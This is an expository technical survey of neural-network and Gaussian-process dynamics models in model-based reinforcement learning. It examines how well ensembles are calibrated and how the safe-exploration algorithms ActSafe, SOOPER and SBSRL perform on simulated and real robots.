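Deep kernels put a neural network in front of the GP, while many researchers working on larger systems dropped the GP and used neural networks to predict the next state directly. A network's prediction time doesn't grow with the dataset, and a network can represent the abrupt changes that contacts cause. But an ordinary network gives a single prediction with no standard deviation, so these researchers needed another way to estimate the uncertainty that a GP provides automatically.

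### A dropout network inside PILCO

*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) keeps PILCO's learning loop but replaces its GPs with a neural network that uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Each random selection leaves a slightly different network, which gives a different prediction of the dynamics. The spread of these predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

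On a simulated cart and pole, each trial lasted 2.5 seconds and produced 25 transitions. Averaged over four runs, the new version, Deep PILCO, needed 26 trials to match PILCO's cost, then improved on it by 25%. Without dropout, the model was still useless after 75 trials, which agrees with the earlier finding that PILCO fails if it ignores model uncertainty. Dropout worked best when it switched off 5% of the units, and 20% was too much.

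Forty trials took 5.85 hours with Deep PILCO and 20.7 hours with PILCO, but only Deep PILCO ran on a graphics processor. Deep PILCO's computing time per trial stays constant partly because it trains on only the latest ten trials, or 250 transitions. Gal and colleagues discarded older data because a network of fixed size fitted the new trials poorly when it also had to fit all the old ones. A GP restricted to the same 250 transitions would also take constant time per trial.

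Deep PILCO keeps the same dropout mask for a whole simulated trajectory, so that a model error persists from step to step as it would in reality. However, after each step it fits a Gaussian to all the simulated states and draws new states from it. The new states are no longer tied to the masks that produced the old ones, so errors at different steps partly cancel, as in PILCO. When the researchers left out this resampling, half of the simulated poles swung clockwise and half anticlockwise, and the controller never learned to keep the pole up.

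### Training several networks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an algorithm that trains several separate networks instead of using dropout.

Each network takes a state and an action, and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every state coordinate. For one coordinate, training minimises

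$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(y_i-\mu(z_i))^2}{\sigma^2(z_i)}+\ln\sigma^2(z_i)\right].$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term. If the typical error near some input is 0.2, the best standard deviation there is also 0.2. The predicted variance can differ between inputs, whereas the standard GP assumes equal noise everywhere. But the predicted variance describes only the noise, and a network that fits its training points too closely will learn a variance that is too small.

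Training five networks on different data gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each network gets a bootstrap sample of $n$ random draws, with replacement, from the $n$ recorded transitions, which contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. The networks also start from different random parameters. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a common variant that randomly weights the transitions for each network instead of drawing separate samples. The paper holds out 10% of the data for validation and trains for at most 20 passes, stopping early if the validation error rises 10% above its lowest value.

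The training loss does not constrain a network's predicted variance away from the data. Chua and colleagues saw this variance collapse to zero or grow without limit in new states, whereas a GP's variance returns to its prior value. They therefore kept the predicted variance between the lowest and highest values found in training. This prevents extreme values, but it leaves disagreement between the networks as the only signal that a state is unfamiliar.

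### Sampled trajectories and the cross-entropy method

PETS has no learned policy. Before each action, it searches for a good sequence of actions with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences from a Gaussian.
2. Predict the reward of each one.
3. Move the Gaussian towards the best sequences and narrow it.
4. Repeat a few times, then apply the first action of the resulting plan.

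PETS predicts the reward of an action sequence by simulating 20 trajectories from the current state and averaging their rewards. At each step, one of the five networks predicts a Gaussian, and the trajectory's next state is drawn at random from it. Averaging over 20 trajectories is a weak test of safety, because an accident that occurs in 1% of trajectories has about an 82% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

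One version of PETS uses a single network throughout each trajectory, and another picks a network at random at every step. The choice matters for safety because it affects the predicted spread. With a single network, the same error repeats along the trajectory, as it would with a fixed but wrong model. If the network changes at every step, the errors partly cancel and the predicted spread is too narrow, by a factor of five in the earlier example of a cart that gets 25 identical pushes.

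Chua and colleagues found that how they simulated trajectories affected reward much less than which model they used. This may be why switching networks within a trajectory became standard. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes it as the typical way to use an ensemble. In a safety check, switching networks is a mistake because it treats model error as noise, as PILCO does.

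### The PETS experiments

The PETS experiments used four simulated tasks. The cart and pole has four state coordinates and one action. A robot arm with 14 state coordinates and seven actions reaches for a target in one task and pushes an object in another. The half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, has 17 state coordinates and six actions.

On all four tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a widely used algorithm without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 1/125 as much as PPO. These results were a new state of the art in 2018. The published curves show the best reward so far, averaged over ten runs, so they can't show whether a controller later got worse, information that safe learning requires.

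On the cart-pole task, a GP controller with moment matching did slightly better than PETS. It was too slow to run on the other three tasks, which are larger, so the two methods were compared only on cart-pole.

The paper also compared four kinds of neural model. Ensembles of networks with a variance output generally performed best, followed by single networks with a variance output, ensembles without one, and single networks without one. The cart-pole task was again the exception. Modeling both kinds of uncertainty therefore improved learning, but none of the tasks had a safety constraint.

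### Short simulations from real states

A year later, *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the planner with a learned policy. Its algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), trains seven networks. It starts many short simulations from states the robot has actually visited, and SAC trains the policy on the results. Starting from real states keeps the simulations short even when the task is long, so model errors have little time to accumulate.

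On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after three million. It learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time. Single-step rollouts of the learned model gave much of the benefit on Hopper. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

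Janner and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the real return $\eta$, given the return $\hat\eta$ that the model predicts:

$$\eta\ge\hat\eta-\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The model error $\epsilon_m$ and the policy change $\epsilon_\pi$ measure differences between probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change, the subtracted amount is 198, although no return can exceed 100. A second theorem covers short simulations, but taken literally it implies that the model should not be used at all.

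They therefore measured how the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data. Putting this measured rate into the theorem justifies short simulations, but it makes the result an estimate rather than a guarantee. The result also concerns reward, not constraints.

Ensembles are still common in 2026. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* calls them a particularly successful architecture. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), which learns from a fixed dataset, trains a pool of 100 networks. In safe reinforcement learning, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its simulations to states and actions where an ensemble is sufficiently certain, using a threshold set by heuristics.

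### Computing time as data grow

The half-cheetah networks in PETS have three hidden layers of 250 units, or about 140,000 weights each. One network takes about 280,000 operations to predict all 17 coordinates, however many transitions it was trained on. An exact GP needs about $n^2$ operations for each coordinate's variance, so it is slower than the network beyond about 130 transitions.

The table compares the GPs with the ensemble of five networks, assuming a trillion operations per second. Fitting the GPs takes 100 optimiser steps, and training the networks takes 20 passes through the data.

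| Transitions | Fitting 17 exact GPs | Training 5 networks | One GP prediction | One network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 17 million operations | 0.28 million |
| 10,000 | 9 minutes | 0.8 s | 1.7 billion | 0.28 million |
| 100,000 | 6.6 days | 8 s | 170 billion | 0.28 million |

Networks often need more than 20 passes when data are few, so the comparison in the first row is too favorable to them. A GP with inducing points also has a constant prediction time, but it could match the network's speed only with about 130 inducing points or fewer.

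Planning is slow even with networks. In one test of the cross-entropy method on the half-cheetah, the planner compared 2,500 action sequences per decision. With 20 trajectories per sequence and plans of, say, 30 steps, each decision would require 1.5 million predictions, which would take about 0.4 seconds at the same computing speed. Chua and colleagues consider anything above 50 milliseconds undesirable for a robot. MBPO avoids this delay because its policy chooses an action without planning.

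### What disagreement measures

An ensemble's total variance for one coordinate has two parts,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2+\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of networks and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means. The first part is the average predicted noise. The second is the disagreement, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. Software that draws a next state from each network and measures the spread mixes the two. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns of this problem and uses a different measure of disagreement, which compares the networks' whole predicted distributions.

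Disagreement among the networks measures how much the prediction depends on the random starting weights and the resampling of the data. It does not capture errors common to all the networks, which can arise because they share an architecture, a training method and most of their data. The confidence theorem for GPs relates the standard deviation to the largest possible error through the RKHS norm, but there is no corresponding theorem relating disagreement to error for these ensembles.

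For example, suppose the sideways force on a tyre rises by 0.1 units per degree of steering up to 10 degrees, then stays at 1 because the tyre slides. Five networks train on data from below 8 degrees, and each learns a straight line with a slope between 0.098 and 0.102. At 16 degrees their predictions lie between 1.57 and 1.63, with a standard deviation of 0.023. The true force is still 1, so the average prediction is wrong by about 27 standard deviations. A GP that fitted a very long length-scale to the same data would make a similar mistake, but an engineer can inspect the length-scale and shorten it, whereas a network has no single setting that controls how it extrapolates.

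Five networks would be too few even without shared errors. If the true value were one more random draw from the distribution that produced the five predictions, it would have a one in three chance of being the highest or lowest of the six values, and so falling outside the ensemble's range. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 199 networks, and this covers only one prediction at one input.

### Measured calibration

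Papers disagree on how far to trust ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026), which also learns from a fixed dataset, describes their epistemic uncertainty as well calibrated and disagreement among their members as a reliable proxy in unfamiliar regions. But it notes that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so the same value can correspond to a small error on one robot and a large error on another. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) more cautiously describes obtaining a provably calibrated model as an open problem, especially when the data change, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic substitute.

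*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested four versions of a dynamics model for robots on trajectories held out from training. All four underestimated the noise by a factor of between ten and ten thousand. The tested method discards the noise predictions, which limits the harm, but PETS and MBPO both use theirs.

The same work tested whether the networks disagree more where their errors are larger. For one-step predictions, the correlation between disagreement and error was positive for 23 of 45 state dimensions, about what chance would produce. The test used only four independent trajectories of 400 steps, so it is weak evidence about ensembles in general. Still, exploration requires disagreement to at least rank states correctly by how unfamiliar they are, and a safety margin also requires it to have the right scale.

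### Recalibration

If a model's errors are consistently larger than it predicts, widening its intervals will help. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues did this for PETS in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of outcomes fall below its 90% limit. This property holds on average over the data and is much weaker than the calibration that a safety proof requires.

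Malik and colleagues set aside some transitions and record how often the outcomes fall below each stated limit. If only 75% fall below the 90% limit, a stated 90% corresponds to an actual 75%. To get a true 90% limit, the method uses a higher stated limit, perhaps 98%. A simple one-dimensional function makes this correction separately for each state coordinate. To measure the remaining miscalibration, they sum the squared differences between stated and observed frequencies. For example, stated values of 50% and 90% with observed values of 40% and 75% give a loss of $0.1^2+0.15^2=0.0325$.

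On the half-cheetah, the recalibrated ensemble came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, using half as much data as the best previous method. On the two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original ensemble. Recalibration adds little computation, so it is generally worth using.

But frequencies that are right on average can be wrong in the states that matter. Suppose a robot spends 99% of its time in familiar states, where the 95% intervals contain 96% of outcomes, and 1% in unfamiliar states, where they contain none. The overall frequency is 95%, so the model counts as perfectly calibrated. In the tyre example, recalibration with data from below 8 degrees would not reveal the error at 16. Recalibration assumes that later data come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

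Even if the uncertainty is correct for each single step, the total over several steps can be too small when a different network makes the prediction at each step. *HopCast* (2025) addresses the calibration of these multi-step predictions, but when it replaced the ensemble in PETS, it performed worse than the ensemble on the cart-pole and reaching tasks.

### Conformal prediction when the policy changes

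Conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues used to set their safety margin, gives an actual guarantee and works with any model. Take $n$ recorded prediction errors and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Then the next error satisfies

$$P(e_{n+1}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof assumes only that the $n+1$ errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to take any rank. If each error is first divided by the ensemble's disagreement, $q$ becomes a multiplier for that disagreement, which solves the scale problem that *UNIQ* describes.

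Successive steps of one episode are not exchangeable, because an error at one step makes a similar error at the next more likely. A researcher can avoid this problem by taking one number from each episode, the largest ratio of error to disagreement. The multiplier then covers all steps of a new episode at once. This method requires more data, since a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 episodes and a 99% guarantee at least 99. These episodes must be separate from the training data and must not destroy the robot.

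Learning breaks the remaining assumption, because a new policy visits different states and the model's errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose 90% of the new policy's steps come from the same distribution as before, and 10% lead to states that the old policy never visited. A guarantee of 95% per step then falls to 85.5%, because it covers none of the new states. These are also the states where an accident is most likely. Collecting new episodes after every change of policy would restore the guarantee, but only after the robot has tried the new policy.

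Adaptive versions can keep the long-run failure rate near its target even when the data change, but the failures can still cluster in a new and dangerous region.

Safe-exploration theory needs a model whose intervals contain the true dynamics, which neither method guarantees. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes such a model and notes that the assumption holds for functions with a bounded norm in a known RKHS. For neural networks, the only support it offers is recalibrating one-step predictions.

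### Learning from few data

GPs are reputed to learn faster than neural networks when data are scarce, and the two early comparisons on the cart-pole task support this. PILCO was ahead of Deep PILCO for about the first 26 trials, and the GP controller slightly outperformed PETS.

Bogoclu, Vosshall and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *Deep Gaussian Covariance Network with Trajectory Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Search*. They gave three models the same number of trials on four simulated tasks and repeated each experiment 20 times. The first model was an ordinary GP with a squared-exponential kernel, and the second was an ensemble of five networks from the PETS software. The third, the deep Gaussian covariance network (DGCN), is a GP whose length-scales and noise level vary with the input. A neural network sets these values, and the GP's kernel combines five standard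 kernels, including three from the Matérn family.

Each task began with 50 to 80 random transitions and continued for 15 or 30 trials. The table gives results for the ensemble and the DGCN with sampled trajectories, and for the ordinary GP with either sampled trajectories or PILCO's moment matching.

| Task | State coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | all three about equal |
| Pendulum | 3 | DGCN and ensemble about equal, ordinary GP worse |
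| Pendulum swing-up | 5 | DGCN learned fastest, with PILCO and the ensemble also among the best |
| Double pendulum | 6 | DGCN best, ensemble also good, ordinary GP moderate |

The ordinary GP therefore had no general advantage with little data. It performed worse than the ensemble even on a pendulum with three state coordinates, where it should have been strongest. But the more flexible GP matched or beat the ensemble on every task, in comparable computing time. Bogoclu and colleagues note that this contradicts the PETS paper's pessimism about GPs. With this little data, the kernel and the method of predicting trajectories seem to matter more than whether the model is a GP or an ensemble.

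Even at this scale, PILCO needed so much time and memory on the swing-up task that the researchers had to train it on only the latest 800 transitions, despite using a cluster with modern graphics processors. All four of their tasks had a single action, and they left tasks with more dimensions to future work.

The comparison also measured only reward. A DGCN's neural network is far more flexible than a handful of length-scales, and the researchers fit it by maximising the marginal likelihood, the same procedure that can make deep kernels overconfident. The DGCN may learn a pendulum task fastest and still give intervals too narrow for a safety check.

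## The same safe-exploration theory with both kinds of model

A safety proof needs a calibrated model, and nobody has proved that an ensemble of neural networks is one. Three overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, have therefore proved safety for their recent algorithms with GPs, then used neural networks for tasks that are too large for a GP. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) presents the algorithm of that name, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, and Vignola and colleagues present SBSRL.

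All three algorithms use expected-cost safety, so a policy counts as safe only if its average total cost stays within the limit $d$ under every function inside the model's intervals. They differ mainly in how they avoid the intractable search for the worst such function.

### ActSafe explores before it earns

ActSafe starts from a set of policies that are already known to be safe. In the theoretical version, a new policy $\pi$ joins the set if some policy $\pi'$ in it satisfies

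$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the worst-case cost of $\pi'$, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on how much the cost of $\pi$ can exceed that of $\pi'$. If $d=25$ and $\pi'$ has a worst-case cost of 15, every policy with $D$ up to 10 joins the set. New data lower the worst-case cost, so the set grows.

For the first $n^*$ episodes, ActSafe ignores the reward and picks the safe policy whose trajectory has the largest total standard deviation, because those data lower the worst-case costs fastest. Unlike SAMBA, which avoids inputs far from its data, ActSafe seeks them out, but only with policies it has certified. After those episodes, it maximises the reward. A learner that maximised the reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy.

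The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode is safe and the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one reachable from the starting set. As and colleagues believe this was the first such result for model-based learning in episodes with continuous states and actions. The number of episodes needed for the guarantee is large, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies that number by at least 64.

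The limit $D$ is also very strict. With episodes of 100 steps, noise of 0.1, and costs and Lipschitz constants of at most 1, $D$ is about $100{,}000\,a$ for two policies whose actions differ by $a$ everywhere. A value of 10 therefore allows a difference of only 0.0001. According to As and colleagues, this version is difficult to implement. Their practical version estimates each policy's worst-case cost directly, which would be just as safe if the estimate were exact and the model calibrated.

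### SOOPER hands over to a cautious policy

SOOPER needs only one safe policy at the start, which may come from a simulator or from old data and may earn little reward. Before each action, the algorithm estimates what the episode would cost if the new policy took that action and the old one, called the prior policy, did everything after it. The new policy may act if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

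where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q_n$ is the estimated cost from now on and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. Leaving out the discount, suppose the budget is 25 and the episode has already cost 10. If the estimate for the rest is 12, the new policy acts. If it is 16, the prior policy takes over.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield works in much the same way, but it needs an invariant set, and on Hopper that set was so small that the robot never moved. SOOPER instead needs a prior policy that meets the cost limit under every plausible model.

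To avoid searching for the worst model, SOOPER predicts with the mean dynamics and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ to the cost of every step. The proof requires

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper bound. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state coordinates, $\beta_N=10$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 29,700. A single step with a standard deviation of 0.001 then adds about 30 to the estimate, more than the whole budget of 25. A learner that used this value would leave nearly everything to the prior policy until its model was extremely accurate.

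The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends where the real one would have switched to the prior policy, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have collected from there. Avoiding the switch therefore increases the learner's reward only if the new policy can do better. In tests, the number of switches fell during training. Without this rule, costs on two tasks stayed high because the learner got no signal that it kept triggering the prior policy.

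SOOPER explores by adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward, so it has no separate reward-free phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that the reward lost over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, up to constants, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. They describe this bound as sublinear in $N$, which is true only if $\Gamma^7$ grows more slowly than $N$. For a Matérn kernel, this requires the smoothness $\nu$ to exceed three times the number of inputs, which is stricter than the $\gamma^3$ condition that already fails on a pendulum. The safety theorem does not depend on this requirement.

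### SBSRL plans for every sampled model

SBSRL draws $M$ functions from the GP and looks for one policy that meets the cost limit under each of them. If $M$ is as large as the sample-count theorem of Prajapat and colleagues requires, one draw is probably within some tolerance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. To cover the remaining difference, SBSRL lowers the cost limit by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

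This is $200{,}000\,\zeta$ with four state coordinates, 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1. Giving up at most 1 unit of the budget would require a draw that matches the true dynamics to within 0.000005, and the required number of draws grows steeply as the tolerance shrinks. Vignola and colleagues call this number a conservative worst case and find that far fewer draws are enough in practice.

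SBSRL's second constraint requires the total standard deviation along a trajectory to reach a threshold. It has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already reaches that threshold. This approach avoids ActSafe's unrewarded episodes and doesn't require choosing a bonus size, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Pendulum and cart-pole with GPs

In their GP experiments, As and colleagues tested ActSafe on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, with ten episodes of exploration each. On the pendulum, the cost was the amount by which the angular speed exceeded 6, and the limit on the expected cost was zero. Since this cost can't be negative, its average is zero only if the speed never exceeds 6, so here expected-cost safety amounts to state-wise safety.

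ActSafe incurred no safety cost on either system. A version that planned with only the GP's mean incurred some, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints. Both later achieved a higher reward than ActSafe.

SBSRL ran on the same two systems with 30 samples and five seeds (independent runs with different random numbers). It met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible return. Constraining only the mean again led to violations on both systems. On the pendulum, SBSRL learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

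This is the clearest evidence so far that a safe learner should not rely on a GP's mean, since the earlier PILCO experiment had no safety constraint.

These successes are much weaker evidence for the theorems, because the code departs from them. Both algorithms draw each transition separately from the GP's prediction, so model errors at different steps partly cancel, as in PILCO. ActSafe takes the highest cost among its sampled trajectories as the worst case and does not widen the GP's standard deviation by $\beta$. Both algorithms replace the hard constraint with a fixed penalty. SBSRL uses 30 samples, the same number as ActSafe, instead of the number in the theorem.

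Vignola and colleagues say openly that their theory does not cover this way of sampling. They also compared it with two methods that draw whole functions, over five seeds each:

| Sampling method | Pendulum return | Cart-pole return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole functions from the prior | −190.3 | −274.8 | none |
| Whole functions from the posterior | −195.6 | −275.1 | small, on cart-pole |
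| Separate draw at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | none |

The violations in the second row came from a single run. Their size averaged 0.0254 over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0568. This is the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean that five non-negative numbers can have, and it occurs only if four of them are zero.

Drawing whole functions from the posterior, which the theory would cover given enough samples, failed in one of five runs. The method outside the theory failed in none of its five runs, but the difference is too small to rank the two methods.

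### What changes with neural networks

The safety proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER need the GP mainly for the confidence theorem, which ensembles lack. The rest of each proof would work for any calibrated model. Both papers suggest recalibration as a substitute, but recalibrated intervals are right only on average.

With neural networks, SBSRL also loses its sample-count theorem, which is about draws from a GP. Nothing guarantees that one of several trained networks is close to the true dynamics at every state. Vignola and colleagues describe their neural version as a heuristic that the GP theorems do not cover.

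Several quantities that the proofs calculate then become settings that somebody chooses:

| Quantity | In the proof | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe's worst-case cost | maximum over all plausible models | predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times the networks' disagreement, with $\lambda$ tuned |
| SOOPER's penalty $\lambda$ | the formula above | chosen, and varied in a test |
| SBSRL's number of models | large enough for the theorem | 5 |
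| SBSRL's exploration threshold | a formula that includes $\beta_n$ | tuned |

For five independent draws to include an accurate one with 95% probability, each would need a 45% chance of being accurate. Five networks trained on the same data are not independent, so this calculation would overestimate their chance of including an accurate one. In a test with 25 runs on cart-pole, five networks were still enough to meet the constraint throughout. Larger ensembles stayed further below the limit and obtained slightly less reward.

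SBSRL's neural version is closer to the theory than its main GP runs in one respect. It estimates a separate total cost for each network and constrains all of them, so one network's errors can't cancel another's. ActSafe's neural version picks a random network at each step and relies on the penalty to compensate for the difference.

The optimiser also affects safety. When As and colleagues replaced ActSafe's solver, which keeps away from the constraint boundary, with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty as it goes, the learner broke the constraint during training. The model and its uncertainty estimate were the same. SBSRL uses an augmented Lagrangian method without breaking the constraint during training, so the result may not apply to other algorithms.

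### How much the learner knows beforehand

The GP learners began the pendulum task with no data and the cart-pole task with a small offline dataset. The neural learners needed far more data. Keeping a randomly initialised network safe is impractical without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, so they gave ActSafe 200,000 warm-up steps during which violations did not count.

Those 200,000 steps are 4% of the 5 million training steps, but at 1,000 steps per episode, the robot completes 200 episodes before the safety requirement begins. On a real machine, those episodes would need supervision or a padded room. In another test, ActSafe trained for 300,000 steps in a simulator and then moved to a version with different motors or friction. Without its pessimism about the model and its cautious solver, it did not always make this change safely.

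Wendl and colleagues trained most of their prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the final task, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. For one task they used 2 million recorded transitions instead. SBSRL trained its first networks on an offline dataset, which in the simulated tasks could come from an unsafe policy.

So the neural experiments all show that an already roughly competent learner can improve without exceeding its cost limit, but none shows safe learning from scratch. Improving a competent learner is closer to what an engineer would want to do with a real robot.

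### Results on larger tasks

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. RWRL adds constraints and changes in dynamics to standard simulated robots, including a humanoid. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also each used a real, small remote-controlled race car that takes 60 actions a second and has to drive round tyres to a goal.

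| Work | Task | Prior knowledge | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Safety Gym from camera images | 200,000 steps | 10 | far lower costs than three rival methods, return slightly below the best |
| Wendl and colleagues | five simulated tasks | policy from an altered simulator | 5 | limit met throughout |
| Wendl and colleagues | cart-pole from camera images | policy from an altered simulator | 5 | limit met, near-optimal return |
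| Wendl and colleagues | real race car | policy from a simulator | 5 | limit met, about twice the prior policy's return |
| Vignola and colleagues | five simulated tasks | offline dataset | 25 | limit met in every run |
| Vignola and colleagues | real race car | 25,000 real transitions | 3 | limit met, return above the prior policy's |

Across three harder Safety Gym tasks, where the robot gets little reward until it succeeds, ActSafe exceeded the safety limit once. For a humanoid that had to walk between poles, As and colleagues claim that ActSafe greatly reduced violations compared with OPAX, but not that it eliminated them.

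Constraints can also speed up learning. On one RWRL cart-pole task, ActSafe explored enough in a million steps, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a much smaller region to explore.

SOOPER also coped with disturbances that its theory does not cover. With random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions that range from −1 to 1, it still stayed within its safety limits on all five tasks, although its prior policies had been trained without such noise. A larger penalty $\lambda$ made it meet the constraint more reliably but slightly reduced its reward.

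Planning with the average prediction was worse with networks too. On the real car, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with a version that constrained only the average of the networks' cost estimates. Both started from the same 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, and learned for 75 episodes. The version that used the average had higher costs during training.

Vignola and colleagues give the car's 45-number observation as a reason for using networks. But the car has only seven state coordinates and two actions. The other numbers are earlier measurements and commands, which the model needs because the motors and cameras respond with a delay. These inputs mostly repeat one another, so they pose a different problem from 45 independent ones. The experiment doesn't include a GP, but Hewing and colleagues used one to help drive a miniature race car at 50 actions a second. Their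 GP needed only five inputs because a physical model supplied most of the prediction. The delays may well make that approach harder here.

### What a few runs can show

If each run has a probability $p$ of violating the constraint, the probability that $n$ independent runs all avoid a violation is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.45$ and $n=5$, this is about 5%. Five runs without a violation are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a learner that violates its constraint in up to 45% of runs.

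| Runs, all without a violation | Highest failure rate per run still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

The apparently strongest evidence, SBSRL's 25 simulated runs, comes from only five sets of pretrained networks, with five runs for each. If safety depends mostly on the pretraining, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs is closer to 45% than to 11%.

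Small experiments are much better at comparing two methods than at measuring how often either one fails. Suppose all five runs that constrained only the mean broke the limit, and none of the five that accounted for model uncertainty did. If the methods were equally safe, this split would occur in 1 of 252 cases. The papers don't report how many of the mean-only runs failed, but the same difference appeared with GPs and with networks, on several tasks and in two papers. It is therefore reasonable to believe that accounting for model uncertainty prevents violations, though the data provide little information about how many remain.

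More runs in simulation would take little computing time. Vignola and colleagues needed less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor for each GP experiment, so 59 runs of one task would take under 90 hours. On the real car, however, it is hard to do more than a few runs.

Averages over runs can also hide failures. On the car, the cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The limit for SBSRL was 15, and the published curve is the mean of three runs. Three runs with costs of 5, 5 and 30 would average 13.3 and appear safe. Wendl and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their simulated tasks by reporting the highest cost at any point in training, estimating each value from 128 trajectories.

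### What "safe" means in these experiments

Even a perfect score would mean only that the average cost stayed under the limit. Rare, severe crashes could still occur. Vignola and colleagues set the car's limit to allow light contact with the tyres.

In Safety Gym the limit is 25 per episode, and each step in a hazard zone counts as 1 toward the limit. A robot that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in one in every episode is safe by this definition. That may be acceptable if the harm is wear on a motor, but not if the hazard is a person.

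The probability $1-\delta$ in the theorems is the probability that the average cost is under the limit in all episodes. The theorems don't bound how bad one episode can be, and Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave constraints on individual states to future work. Their methods also assume that somebody resets the system after each episode, and both papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

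### Correcting actions with an ensemble

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduces X-MPSC, which leaves the learner's objective unchanged and instead corrects its actions before the system takes them. X-MPSC plans with an ensemble of neural networks and surrounds the planned trajectory with a tube meant to contain the real trajectory, much as Koller and colleagues used ellipsoids.

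The method needs no prior knowledge beyond offline data from a safe controller. The paper reports significantly fewer constraint violations than with comparable learning algorithms. The tube has to satisfy the constraint at each predicted step, so this approach is closer to state-wise safety than a limit on average cost is. But the tube is only as reliable as the ensemble used to compute it. The planner also has to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, which SOOPER and SBSRL avoid by training a policy beforehand.

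### The case for giving up the proof

Wendl and colleagues argue that existing methods with safety guarantees rarely scale to complex tasks, and that those that do scale are usually unsafe while they learn. As and colleagues point out that earlier provable methods that kept an explicit safe set could handle controllers with only a few parameters, while ActSafe's policy for camera images has 750,000. They consider the theory useful even where its assumptions fail, because it can still guide the design of an algorithm, which should be pessimistic about constraints and explore only with policies that pass the pessimistic test.

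The experiments support that view fairly well. The neural versions violated their constraints less often than the alternatives, and removing the pessimism usually made them less safe. For a robot whose collisions do little damage, a large reduction in violations is worth having even without a proof, particularly if the alternative is an ordinary learning algorithm.

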